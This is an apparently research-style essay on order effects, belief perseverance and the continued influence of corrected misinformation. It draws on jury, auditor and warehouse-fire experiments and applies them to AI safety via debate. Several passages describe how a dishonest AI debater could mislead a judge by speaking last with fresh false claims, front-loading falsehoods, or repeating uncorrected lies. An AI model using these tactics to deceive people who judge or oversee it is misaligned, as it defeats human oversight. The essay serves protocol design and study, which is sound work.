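The weight of an argument depends on the strength of the person's current belief, *S*ₖ₋₁. It is α*S*ₖ₋₁ for an opposing argument and β(1 − *S*ₖ₋₁) for a supporting one, where α and β, both between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivities to each kind. If both are 1, an opposing argument of absolute strength *s* lowers belief by *S*ₖ₋₁ × *s*, and a supporting one raises it by (1 − *S*ₖ₋₁) × *s*. The stronger a belief is, the more an opposing argument lowers it and the less a supporting one raises it, which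 Ibrahim and Shehata call a contrast or surprise effect in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*.

Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and hears one argument on each side, both of strength 0.6.

| Order | Start | After first argument | After second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, then opposition | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Opposition, then support | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

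In the first row, support raises belief by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and opposition then lowers it by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The opposition has the larger effect because there is more belief to lose by the time it comes, so the side that speaks last has an advantage.

The gap between the two orders is 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). With full sensitivity, the gap always equals the product of the two arguments' strengths, whatever the starting belief, so stronger arguments produce a larger order effect. Two arguments of strength 0.2 produce a gap of only 0.04. Order makes no difference if both arguments support the claim, because each removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt. For example, arguments of strength 0.6 and 0.2 reduce a doubt of 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 in either order.

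A Bayesian judge would end at 0.5 in both rows. As Trueblood and Busemeyer (2012) explain in *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning*, the probability of two pieces of evidence occurring together does not depend on their order, so Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way. An argument that moves belief from 0.5 to 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 4, and an equally strong argument on the other side brings it back to 0.5. To move belief from 0.8 to 0.32, the opposing argument would need a ratio of 8.5 against the claim. The judge in the example therefore treats the opposing argument as about twice as strong when it comes second as when it comes first.

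Recency effects can also arise when people neglect their earlier beliefs. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* tests a model in which people multiply their earlier belief, expressed as log odds, by a number below 1 each time they update. The oldest evidence loses the most weight because it goes through the most updates. With a multiplier of 0.8, a judge who starts at 50% and hears two opposing arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, ends up 57% confident in the side that spoke last. Overrating or underrating each new argument by a constant factor would not cause an order effect.

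### Predictions for different tasks

Hogarth and Einhorn distinguished step-by-step judging, in which a person revises a judgment after each item of evidence, from end-of-sequence judging, in which the person judges once, after the last item. They also distinguished series of up to about a dozen items from longer ones, and simple, familiar items from complex or unfamiliar ones. They made the following predictions for evidence that points both ways.

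| Task | Judging step by step | Judging at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

When a task is short and simple, a person who judges only at the end treats the first item as an anchor and adjusts once for everything else, usually too little. When the items are complex, combining them all at the end takes too much memory, so the person silently updates their judgment after each item, as in step-by-step judging. In a long series, people grow tired or settled in their view and become less sensitive to each new item.

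Research has generally supported the prediction that when people judge step by step, the information they see last has more influence. Trueblood and Busemeyer describe an experiment in which 315 physicians estimated the chance that a patient had an infection. Their average estimate was 67% at first. In one group, it rose to 78% after the physicians read the patient's history and examination findings, then fell to 51% after they saw her laboratory results. In the other group, it fell to 44% after they saw the laboratory results, then rose to 59% after they read the history.

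These figures allow a small test of the formula. The laboratory results removed 34% of the existing belief in the group that saw them first, and the history removed 33% of the existing doubt in the group that saw it first. If each had the same strength when seen second, the formula predicts that the physicians would end at 51% in one order and 63% in the other. They ended at 51% and 59%, so the formula was exact for one order and 4 points too high for the other.

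*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that when evidence conflicted, the items presented later had more influence on judgments. This recency effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, as expected if it depends on the product of their strengths. Training intended to help participants understand the task did not remove the effect. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) predicts that auditors should reach the same conclusion regardless of order when all the evidence points one way.

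*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) reports an experiment that is closer to a debate. Two speakers with opposite interests showed participants evidence about whether a set of five sticks was long or short, and participants responded after each speaker. When the two pieces of evidence were equally strong, the second had more influence.

The evidence is more mixed for the model's predictions about judgments made only at the end of a sequence. Primacy appears in simple tasks. In *Number averaging behavior*, people who guessed the average of a series of numbers only at the end gave more weight to the early numbers. For complex evidence, the model predicts recency. Some studies of legal judgment have found this effect, but a recent direct comparison did not.

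In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some participants judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and the rest did so after each set of four. Among those who judged after every piece, the final estimate averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Among those who judged after each set, the order made no significant difference.

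In a second study, 93 people judged the first set of evidence piece by piece and the second set as a whole. Final estimates were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency depends on judging the final evidence piece by piece. They suggest that people who take in a set of evidence together build it into a story, in which the original order matters less. But with fewer than fifty people in each group, this study could have missed a recency effect of 10 points.

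Participants who updated their estimate of guilt after each piece of evidence also rated how likely that evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were not guilty. At each step, their new estimate was close to what Bayes' rule gives for those ratings and their previous estimate. Bayes' rule alone produces no order effect, so either small departures from it added up over eight steps, or people rated the same evidence differently depending on what they had already read. The second would mean that reinterpretation, as well as uneven adjustment, contributes to recency.

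Other models can fit the same data. Trueblood and Busemeyer compared two versions of the belief-adjustment model with one that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. In the quantum model, examining one piece of evidence changes the state of mind in which a person considers the next. Using this mathematics implies nothing about the physics of the brain. The quantum model fitted best in an experiment in which 291 people judged criminal cases with strong or weak arguments on each side.

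The belief-adjustment model is also so flexible that some of its failures are hard to recognise. Qiao and Lagnado note that their task counts as complex, but may not have been complex enough to make people update silently. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* applies the model to a game of inflating virtual balloons, and allows that players may have judged step by step, at the end, or by switching between the two. Unless researchers classify a task before they see the results, they can often find a version of the model that fits.

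### Applying the model to three debate formats

In the model, each argument's strength is independent of the other arguments, so a reply cannot cancel an earlier argument, as the honest debater's does by pointing out that even the western edge of Los Angeles does not reach 119 degrees west. The model therefore predicts only how an argument's position in the debate affects the judgment when the replies are equally good.

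**A verdict after one reading.** A judge who reads four or six turns on an unfamiliar subject and then decides has a short, complex task, so the model predicts recency, meaning that later arguments count more. Suppose the honest debater's argument has strength 0.7 and the dishonest debater's has strength 0.5. A judge who starts undecided ends with a belief of 0.78 in the true answer if the honest debater speaks last. If the dishonest debater speaks last, that belief is 0.43, so the judge favors the false answer even though the argument for it is weaker.

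That result depends on full sensitivity. If α and β are both 0.5, the two figures become 0.59 and 0.51, and the honest debater wins in either order. Qiao and Lagnado's findings also suggest that a judge who takes in the whole exchange before deciding may give later arguments little extra weight. So in this format, order should change the outcome mainly in close debates, and less often than the full-sensitivity example suggests.

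Researchers may ask the judge for a probability after every speech to see which arguments change the judge's belief. Asking after every speech favours the last speaker, both in the model and in the experiments. If all arguments have strength 0.6 and the honest debater speaks first in each round, belief in the true answer goes from 0.50 to 0.80, 0.32, 0.73 and 0.29. If the honest debater speaks second, it goes from 0.50 to 0.20, 0.68, 0.27 and 0.71. The second round widens the gap between the two orders from 36 points to 42, so adding rounds does not cancel the advantage of speaking last.

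Asking for the rating may itself add to the effect. In four experiments on opinion surveys with 868 people, White and colleagues found that participants who had rated one item gave the next a more contrasting rating than participants who had only read the first. An earlier version of the belief-adjustment model could not predict this difference, but the version they developed can. The experiment with tentative verdicts points to another risk, that judges who have committed to a side become reluctant to change it.

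Researchers could avoid both problems by asking for a single probability at the end. If they need to track the judge's opinion during the debate, they could ask after each round, once both sides have spoken. They could measure the effect of these interim questions by giving some judges the same transcript without them.

In a debate of twenty or more turns, the judge's falling sensitivity to new arguments should give the early ones more influence. In the example with two arguments of strength 0.6, primacy replaces recency once the judge responds to the second argument less than 62.5% as strongly as to the first. A dishonest debater could then gain by making its most persuasive false claims early. If an honest debater saves the decisive passage for the eighteenth turn, the judge may have stopped revising their judgment by then.

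This prediction has less support than the one for step-by-step judging, and it depends on what the judge treats as one item. A transcript with forty short exchanges is a long series if the judge weighs each exchange separately, but a short one if the judge groups them into three or four disputed points. For the short series, the model predicts that the point argued last will count most.

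## Who gains from speaking last, in court and in AI debates

The belief-adjustment model predicts an advantage for the last speaker when listeners revise their judgment after each speech. Legal systems differ on who speaks last. Under *Rule 29.1. Closing Argument* of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure (2015), the US government argues first, the defence answers, and the government then rebuts. British rules let the defendant make the final representations, as Qiao and Lagnado note. German law guarantees the defendant the last word. German courts have extended this right to defence lawyers, who may speak again if the prosecutor responds to them (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, 2017).

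### Two advantages in one rule

American lawyers usually justify letting the prosecution speak last by its burden of proof, since it has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Kerzetski (2020), in *Suggest Change to Fed. R. Civ. P. 29.1*, asked the federal rules committee to abolish the government's rebuttal, and attached a 2000 article by the law professor John Mitchell. Mitchell objects that American criminal procedure gives the defendant nearly every other formal advantage, even at the expense of truth, because it treats convicting an innocent person as a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. He also reports a practical argument for the existing order, which is that a defendant can appeal if the prosecutor says something improper in the rebuttal, but the prosecution would have no remedy if a defence lawyer did the same.

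A few states have tried other arrangements. Minnesota gave the defendant the last argument in every criminal trial until legislators changed the law. Florida once did the same for defendants who offered no testimony except their own, but its current *Rule 3.381. Final Arguments* gives the prosecution the first and last speeches, unless the defence makes no closing argument. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2021) put Kerzetski's suggestion on its May agenda. Qiao and Lagnado still described the old federal order in 2025.

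The federal rule gives prosecutors two separate advantages. They hear the defense's argument before replying, and they have the last word, which nobody can answer. Defendants get only the first advantage. The drafting committee's notes, reproduced on the legal information site Justia, say that defendants should know the prosecution's actual arguments before deciding whether and how to reply.

In *United States v. Smith* (2020), the trial court had let prosecutors skip their opening argument but keep their rebuttal, so the defence had to speak without hearing the government's argument. According to Justia's summary, the appeals court ruled that this broke the rule on the order of arguments and made it harder for the defendant to rebut the government, but it upheld the conviction.

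In the Reno debate, a dishonest debater who speaks second can read the longitude given for Reno and prepare an excuse for it. If it also speaks last, it can invent a new longitude for Los Angeles, and the honest debater will have no turn left to correct it.

### Order effects in simulated trials

In 1972 Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli varied whether mock jurors received the prosecution's or the defence's evidence first, and whether the arguments ran from weak to strong or from strong to weak. Later evidence had more influence in three of the four conditions, and Thibaut and Walker later claimed that this recency effect pervades criminal trials.

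Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, tested that claim and found the opposite. Pennington argued that earlier experiments had not reproduced courtroom procedure well enough, so the new experiment kept the structure of a criminal trial and changed only the order of witnesses and testimony. Jurors convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses, and the most incriminating parts of their testimony, came first.

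Kristi Costabile and Stanley Klein again found a recency effect in four studies in 2005. The same incriminating evidence led to more guilty verdicts when the last witness presented it than when the first witness did. They linked this effect to jurors' memory of the evidence.

Engel and colleagues designed their experiments in Bonn with the difference between US and German law in mind, but they varied the order of the evidence and left out closing speeches. Participants read about an employee accused of stealing money from a company safe. An eyewitness was confident of having seen him there, but someone else had seen him soon afterwards in a place he could hardly have reached in time. Participants saw each piece of evidence on the screen once and could not go back to it.

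The first experiment, with 221 people, compared a mixed order of evidence with one that put the incriminating evidence first and the defence evidence last. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* reports conviction rates of 40% for the mixed order and 32% when the defence evidence came last. That difference could be due to chance, but participants' estimates of the probability of guilt also fell by about 10 points, which is harder to explain that way.

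The second experiment had 332 participants and added the reverse order, with the incriminating evidence last. Some participants also gave a provisional verdict halfway through. The table shows the conviction rates implied by the researchers' statistical model.

| Evidence that came last | Convictions without a provisional verdict | Convictions after a provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 28% | 33% |
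| Mixed order throughout | 41% | 45% |
| Prosecution | 55% | 58% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 25 to 27 points, about three times the shift that Liu and colleagues measured for persuasive styles. Many people changed their minds after giving a provisional verdict. Among those who had seen only incriminating evidence at that point, 61% leaned towards conviction, but only 33% convicted at the end. Among those who had seen only defence evidence, the share favouring conviction rose from 12% to 58%.

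Engel and colleagues conclude that the defendant should have the last word, since courts should be especially careful to avoid false convictions. An AI debate aims for the correct answer, so a verdict for the wrong one is a mistake whichever debater gave it. The Bonn case has something like a correct answer, because two of the researchers had earlier calculated that the probability of guilt, given all the evidence, was above 99.9%. By that standard, hearing the defence last made the verdicts less accurate, though it would have made them more accurate if the evidence had favoured innocence.

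### Why the simulations disagree

The studies disagree partly because they varied different things. Walker and colleagues changed which side came first, while Pennington changed where the strongest witnesses and testimony appeared in the trial. A prosecutor could therefore gain both from opening with the best witness and from speaking after the defence. But this difference does not explain why Costabile and Klein found the opposite of Pennington, since they also moved evidence from one witness to another. A single damaging fact may be easier to forget than a run of strong witnesses, but neither experiment tested whether this explains the conflicting results.

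A 1985 experiment by Gary Wells and colleagues, as described by Engel and colleagues, adds to the evidence for primacy. The defence did better if it made its opening statement early, ideally before the prosecution's. In an opening statement, unlike a closing argument, a lawyer can tell jurors what to look for in evidence they have not yet seen. Lawson had already told lawyers in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion* (1968) that primacy appears only under certain conditions.

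Recency also depends on when people make their judgments. In a 1998 experiment by José Kerstholt and Janet Jackson, people who assessed guilt after each item of evidence always showed recency, while those who judged only at the end showed it only if they had received background information. Qiao and Lagnado's participants judged a scenario loosely based on the case of Sally Clark, a British mother wrongly convicted of killing her two sons. They showed recency only when they judged the final evidence piece by piece, both in their verdicts and in their probability estimates.

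The Bonn results seem to contradict this, since many of those participants judged only once and still favoured the side that came last. The way the evidence was presented may explain the difference. Qiao and Lagnado gave their end-of-set group four items together, which readers could compare and combine. The Bonn participants saw each item once and could not return to it, so they may have updated their opinion after each item without being asked to. If so, a debate judge who can reread the whole transcript should favour the last speaker less than one who listens live.

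One older result does not fit this account. In a 1969 experiment by Vernon Stone, the side that mock jurors read first had a clear advantage, even though they gave a tentative verdict after each side's case, which should have favored the side they read last.

A 1962 study by Chester Insko suggests that the content of a speech can matter more than when it is given. Some statements to jurors discussed and dismissed the other side's evidence, while others covered only their own. The second statement had the advantage when only it addressed the opposing evidence, but the first had the advantage when only it did so and jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute. In an ordinary debate the second speaker is better placed to answer the other side, so researchers can easily mistake the benefit of a good answer for a benefit of position.

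### An AI judge that favoured the second debater

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared simultaneous with sequential debates on 145 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. Four AI models debated each other in every pairing, and each side had three turns of about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

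Each pair of models held 290 debates, two on every question, with each model opening once. If speaking order made no difference, the second debater would have won about 145 of them, and rarely more than 161. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won significantly more than half. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Carro and colleagues name both advantages of going second as possible causes. The second debater has one more chance to attack an argument it has read, and nobody can refute its last speech. In their sequential format, the second debater always has both advantages, so it is impossible to tell from the win counts how much each contributed.

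The way the debaters chose their positions may be a third cause. Before each sequential debate, the opening model read a description of the judge and picked a side to defend, and its opponent got the other side. The researchers had written these descriptions to conflict with the opinions the models had given earlier, and the models often switched to the view the described judge would likely hold. But the real judge had no such character and was told to be objective. The opening debater therefore often chose its side to suit the wrong judge, which could leave the second debater with the side both models had originally supported.

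The side that the opening model chose may well have been easier to defend. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their own earlier opinions. The judge also tended to pick the same side of a question whichever models were debating, with an average agreement of 86% across the sequential debates. Letting each model open once cancels out differences in skill between the models, but it doesn't cancel out an advantage that one side has, because the model that opened also chose its side first. If both models chose the same side when opening, that side was always argued first.

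The researchers could check this with the debates they already have. On questions where the two models chose opposite sides, each side spoke first once and second once. If the second debater still won more often on those questions, the choice of sides could not be the reason.

None of these results measures judge accuracy, because the questions had no agreed answers. They also don't separate the advantage of reading the opponent's turns before replying from the advantage of having the last word. A format that could separate them would have the debaters take turns as usual but write their final speeches simultaneously. The second debater would still read the first one's earlier turns before replying, but both final speeches would go unanswered. If the second debater's advantage disappeared, the last word would be the likely cause.

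### Human judges and the side that spoke first

Human judges showed the opposite pattern in Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, favoring the side that spoke first. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without a special persuasive style, the figures were 75% and 32%.

The second speaker in these debates had less to gain from its position than the second debater in the sequential debates of Carro and colleagues, because it had not read what the first speaker wrote. Each AI debater wrote its main argument independently, and its rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the opponent's accusation. Both findings could be true if the advantage comes from reading the opponent's turn rather than from speaking last. But the two experiments also differed in their questions and in whether the judge was a person.

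A more basic problem with the 63% and 41% is that the order of the sides never changed within a story. The true side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories. If all four stories were equally difficult, the figures would mean that speaking first adds about 11 points to a side's chance of winning. If the stories in which the true side spoke first were 22 points easier, order had no effect. If they were 32 points easier, speaking last was an advantage.

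Liu and colleagues state in their appendix that balancing speaking order across stories lets them estimate its effect without confounding. Balancing ensures that the true side spoke first about as often as second, but it does not separate the effect of order from differences between the stories. They did not adjust for story, and no adjustment could have solved the problem, because a statistical model with a separate term for each story would have no remaining variation in order with which to estimate its effect.

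The calculation behind the reported significance level (*p* < 0.001) assumes that the 369 verdicts are independent evidence about order, but they come from only four stories. Judges were most accurate on the two stories in which the true side spoke first. If order had no effect and the researchers had picked those two stories at random, this would still happen one time in six.

Other figures from the study provide a rough check on how difficult the stories were. Readers of the original mysteries had voted online on who was guilty, and the table gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes cast for either of the two suspects in the debate. It also shows how many of six AI judges chose correctly in the plain debate, and the accuracy of the 242 human judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

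| Story | Side that spoke first | Culprit's share of readers' guilty votes | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | True | 84% | 3 of 6 | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | True | 53% | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | False | 58% | 3 of 6 | 29% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | False | 86% | 5 of 6 | 51% |

Each pair contained one story that readers found easy and one they found hard, and readers did slightly worse on average on the first pair (68% against 72%). The AI judges also did worse on the first pair. Neither result suggests that the first pair was easier, which makes a real advantage for the first speaker more plausible.

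But a debate can be easier or harder to judge than the story behind it, because the human judges read only the evidence the debaters selected. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the thief's high heels left marks in a bedroom carpet. For that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Across both stories in which the true side spoke second, only three judges gave physical evidence as their main reason. The debates in which the true side spoke first may therefore have contained better clues. The AI judges are also an imperfect check, because they may have had their own order bias.

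The researchers could have avoided the problem with little extra work. Neither side's speeches depended on the other's wording, so they could have shown half the judges of each story the same speeches with the other side speaking first. They could then have compared the two orders within each story, using the same evidence.

### First speakers among AI agents who vote

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, also report a first-speaker advantage, but in a different task. Three AI agents, one stronger than the other two, answered multiple-choice questions by majority vote. They spoke in turn for four rounds and could change their answers. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on 798 questions, with the stronger agent speaking either before or after the weaker pair. When the stronger agent spoke last, it had less influence on the group's answer, and the group was less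 accurate.

In this experiment, the first agent could persuade the others before they had given their own answers in the discussion, and no outside judge chose between fixed positions. In AI safety via debate, opponents normally keep defending their assigned answers, so the first speaker cannot gain influence this way.

Xu and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which AI agents read viewpoints that others had written independently. The viewpoints placed later had more influence. Speaking order changes what later agents write, while reading order changes only how a reader weighs finished texts. The two can evidently have opposite effects, even among AI systems.

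### What swapping the order removes

The two turns in each round of a simultaneous debate make sense in either order. In 2025, Carro and colleagues showed the judge every simultaneous debate in both orders, which doubled the number of verdicts they needed. They could not do this with the sequential debates, because the second speaker's reply would have appeared before the argument it answered.

An AI judge can read the same debate in both speaking orders. A person who has judged it in one order already knows the arguments, so researchers need a second person to judge the other order, or they must choose the order at random for each judge. Random assignment balances out the advantage of speaking order over many debates without doubling the number of judges, though any single verdict may still depend on the order.

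As an invented example, suppose a judge follows the arguments in 70 of 100 debates and picks the side shown last in the other 30. If the honest debater always appears last, it wins all 30, and the judge looks more accurate than it is. Swapping the order cancels this advantage, because a judge who sees each debate both ways picks each side once in those 30. But the judge still isn't following the arguments in those debates, so the 30 ties give a training algorithm no information about which side argued better.

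The simultaneous format also leaves both debaters' last speeches unanswered. The dishonest debater can introduce a new false claim in the final round, and showing the speeches in the other order does not help, because neither version contains a reply. The honest debater can do the same with a true claim, but a true claim gains less from going unanswered, because an opponent could not have exposed it as false.

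This is also why tossing a coin for the last turn in a sequential debate may be fair to both debaters without protecting the accuracy of the verdicts. Suppose the honest debater would win 60% of debates if neither side had the last word. Speaking last might raise that to 66%, because the honest debater can clear up a misunderstanding. If the dishonest debater speaks last and lies, the honest debater's share might fall to 46%. A coin toss would then give an average of 56%, which is lower than if neither side had the last word. No experiment with human judges has measured these figures.

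Debate designers can limit the last speaker's advantage by forbidding new evidence in the last round, as Liu and colleagues did for their rebuttals. German courts let the defendant introduce new evidence even in the last word, which suits a rule meant to protect one side. In an AI debate, the ban would work only if someone enforced it, and a judge without access to the source material may not recognise new evidence when a debater presents it as an interpretation of earlier evidence.

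## Beliefs that survive refutation

Even when the honest debater has a last turn and uses it well to refute a false claim, the judge may follow the reply, agree that the claim was wrong, and still end up closer to the false answer than if nobody had made the claim. Psychologists have studied two forms of this. In belief perseverance, people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. In the continued influence effect, people remember a correction but still use the information it corrected in later reasoning.

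In the Reno debate, the judge might accept that being on the coast proves nothing about longitude. But when the judge first heard about the Pacific, they may have pictured California as a strip running due north and south, with Nevada to its east. The honest debater refuted the claim about the coast but never mentioned this picture, in which Los Angeles is still further west than Reno.

### Explanations that outlast their evidence

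The classic demonstration is *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), which reports two experiments, one with 60 female high-school students and one with 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their social sensitivity, and then received invented scores. According to *Belief Perseverance*, an entry on the website Changing Minds, the experimenters told a third of them that they had got 10 of 25 right, a third 17 and a third 24. Afterwards the experimenters explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and assigned them at random.

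*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) describes students who understood and accepted that the scores they had been given were false. Those with high scores still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those with low ones. People who had only watched formed similar impressions and kept them too, so hurt or flattered pride cannot be the whole explanation. The effect mostly disappeared when Ross and colleagues also explained how such impressions outlast the evidence for them.

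Anderson and colleagues tested whether belief in a general theory could also survive refutation. They gave 60 Stanford students short case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one not, with each man's answers to questions about taking risks. Half the students read about a successful firefighter who preferred risky choices, and the other half read about one who preferred cautious choices. Some students wrote an explanation of the pattern. The experimenters then told most of the students that both cases were fictitious, that other students had read the opposite, and that nobody in the laboratory knew the true relationship. Finally, all the students gave their opinion of how risk-taking relates to success.

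The table shows the average answer of students who had read that risk-takers succeed minus the average answer of those who had read the opposite. If the disclosure had worked completely, this difference would have been about zero.

| Question | No disclosure | Disclosure, no written explanation | Disclosure after a written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more often good firefighters choose risk than bad ones (percentage points) | 111 | 54 | 74 |
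| The same, for five new risk questions (percentage points) | 81 | 36 | 68 |
| Predictions for four new trainees (scale from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

Among students who had written an explanation, 67% to 84% of the original gap remained, compared with 15% to 48% among those who wrote nothing. Each group had only ten students, so these percentages are rough. The effect of writing was statistically significant when the researchers combined the three questions, but not on the first question alone.

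The students understood the disclosure well enough to describe it accurately, and none said they suspected it was untrue. They thought it was irrelevant because the relationship they had read about now seemed right to them anyway. One student warned the experimenters that the study would fail because nobody could be persuaded of the opposite relationship.

Anderson and colleagues think the explanations no longer depended on the cases. A student who reasons that firefighters must take risks to rescue people has an argument that would hold even if neither firefighter existed. Keeping the belief isn't always irrational, because the fictitious cases may have reminded students of something true about firefighting, which remains a good reason for the belief. But the experimenters assigned the stories by chance and the two groups ended with opposite beliefs, so at least one group had moved away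 from the truth.

Siebert and Siebert (2023) repeated the basic procedure with 366 people in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*. The average belief that risk-takers make better firefighters rose from 4.26 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale after people read an invented study. It fell to 5.10 after they learned the study was invented, which undid only about a third of the increase.

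The researchers then tried three remedies on the 251 people whose beliefs had persisted. Reading three arguments for the opposite view lowered the average from 5.40 to 3.87, slightly below where these people had started. Writing such arguments lowered it only from 5.33 to 4.78, and a warning about belief perseverance had almost the same effect. A fourth group received no remedy and did not change. The supplied arguments may have pushed opinion the other way without removing the first explanation, so the return to the starting point doesn't prove that the false study had lost its influence. A debater trying to win back a judge may not need to remove that influence.

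### The warehouse fire

Experiments on the continued influence effect usually correct one detail in a longer account. In Johnson and Seifert (1993), *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, students read a series of short reports about a fire in a stationery warehouse. An early report said that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. For some students, a later report said that the closet had been empty. The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and the researchers counted answers that relied on the paint and gas.

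In the main experiment, 81 students read one of four versions. The figures are averages per student.

| What the reports contained | Answers relying on paint and gas | Answers relying on arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a report that the closet was empty | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| The same correction, plus signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
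| Signs of arson, and no mention of paint and gas | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The bare correction had almost no effect, although 95% of the students who received it remembered it. The correction worked much better when the reports also included another cause, petrol-soaked rags found in suspicious circumstances. Only 75% of those students remembered the correction, so better memory cannot explain the difference.

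Johnson and Seifert argue that people keep using the paint and gas because nothing else explains the explosions and the toxic smoke. An earlier experiment supports this: when the reports placed the paint and gas in a shop across the street, students remembered them but rarely used them to explain the fire. In the same experiment, only 13% of all participants blamed the paint and gas when asked directly what was responsible. People can therefore give a sensible answer to the direct question and still reason from the discredited detail when answering other questions.

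The rival cause looks less successful in the last column of the table. Students who read about arson still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as those who received no correction. Some may have written down the new cause alongside the old one instead of replacing the old one.

In a fuller report of this research, published in 1994, Johnson and Seifert found that students relied on the false detail just as much when the correction came immediately as when it came later. If the effect came only from conclusions people drew before the correction and failed to revise, an early correction should have prevented most of it.

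Psychologists disagree about why people keep relying on a false claim after it has been corrected. On one account, people build a mental model of the event and cannot remove the false part without a replacement. On another, they store the claim and its correction separately and sometimes recall only the claim. Being able to reread the transcript should protect a judge from recalling only the claim, but not from keeping the false part for lack of a replacement.

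In *I know It's false*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) reproduced the 1994 result with 44 French speakers, comparing people who read the false detail and its correction with people who read neither. They also describe a less clear result from 2019, in which the comparison group never read the original claim but read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. This group referred to the paint and gas as often as the group that had read the claim. Either the correction had worked fully, or the denial alone had made people think of paint and gas.

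Explaining where a false claim came from may not make a correction more effective. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) presented the warehouse fire as a series of social media posts. Some readers learned only that the claim about paint and gas was false, while others also learned that it had been a deliberate lie or an honest mistake. The researchers found no evidence that either explanation reduced people's reliance on the claim more than the plain correction did. They also describe a 2011 experiment by Green and Donahue, in which readers thought worse of an author who had made up a report than of one who had mixed up the facts, but the false report influenced their beliefs equally in both cases.

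When a debater catches an opponent lying, the judge may turn against the liar, as judges usually did in the study by Michael and colleagues. The judge may still reason from the lie, because knowing why someone said something false doesn't explain what caused the explosions.

### Why a correction can be large and incomplete

Researchers can measure how much a correction achieved by comparing people who read a false claim and its correction with people who read only the claim. To measure how much of the claim's effect remains, they can compare the first group with people who never read the claim. Suppose a claim raises belief from 30 to 70 on a 100-point scale and a correction lowers it to 45. The correction has a large effect, removing 25 points, but belief is still 15 points higher than it was before the claim.

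The 2017 meta-analysis *Debunking*, by Sally Chan and colleagues, found this pattern in 52 samples with 6,878 people. False information had a very large effect on beliefs (*d* between 2.41 and 3.08). Corrections also had a large effect (1.14 to 1.33), but the false information still had a large effect after it was corrected (0.75 to 1.06). This remaining effect was larger when people had generated reasons in support of the false information, as one would expect from the firefighter experiments.

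In experiments with more detailed corrections, beliefs changed more after the correction, but more of the misinformation also persisted. One possible reason for the persistence is that researchers write longer corrections for claims that are harder to dislodge. The experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot show what adding detail to a given correction would do. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Debunking study suggests ways to counter misinformation and correct 'fake news'* (2017), the 52 samples came from only 20 experiments in eight research reports, some of them about the warehouse fire.

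In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that false claims had a much smaller effect after correction, *r* = −0.05. In the yes-or-no terms used earlier for sidedness, people who read a corrected claim differed by 5 percentage points from people who never read it. Chan and colleagues' figures would correspond to a difference of 35 points or more. The two analyses covered different experiments, so how much of a false claim's effect survives correction probably depends heavily on the material, and neither average is a safe estimate for a debate.

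Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview or came from the source of the false information. They worked less well when that source was credible, when people had encountered the claim several times, or when the correction was delayed. A dishonest debater makes correction harder by repeating a false claim every round and by never withdrawing it, since the correction then has to come from someone else.

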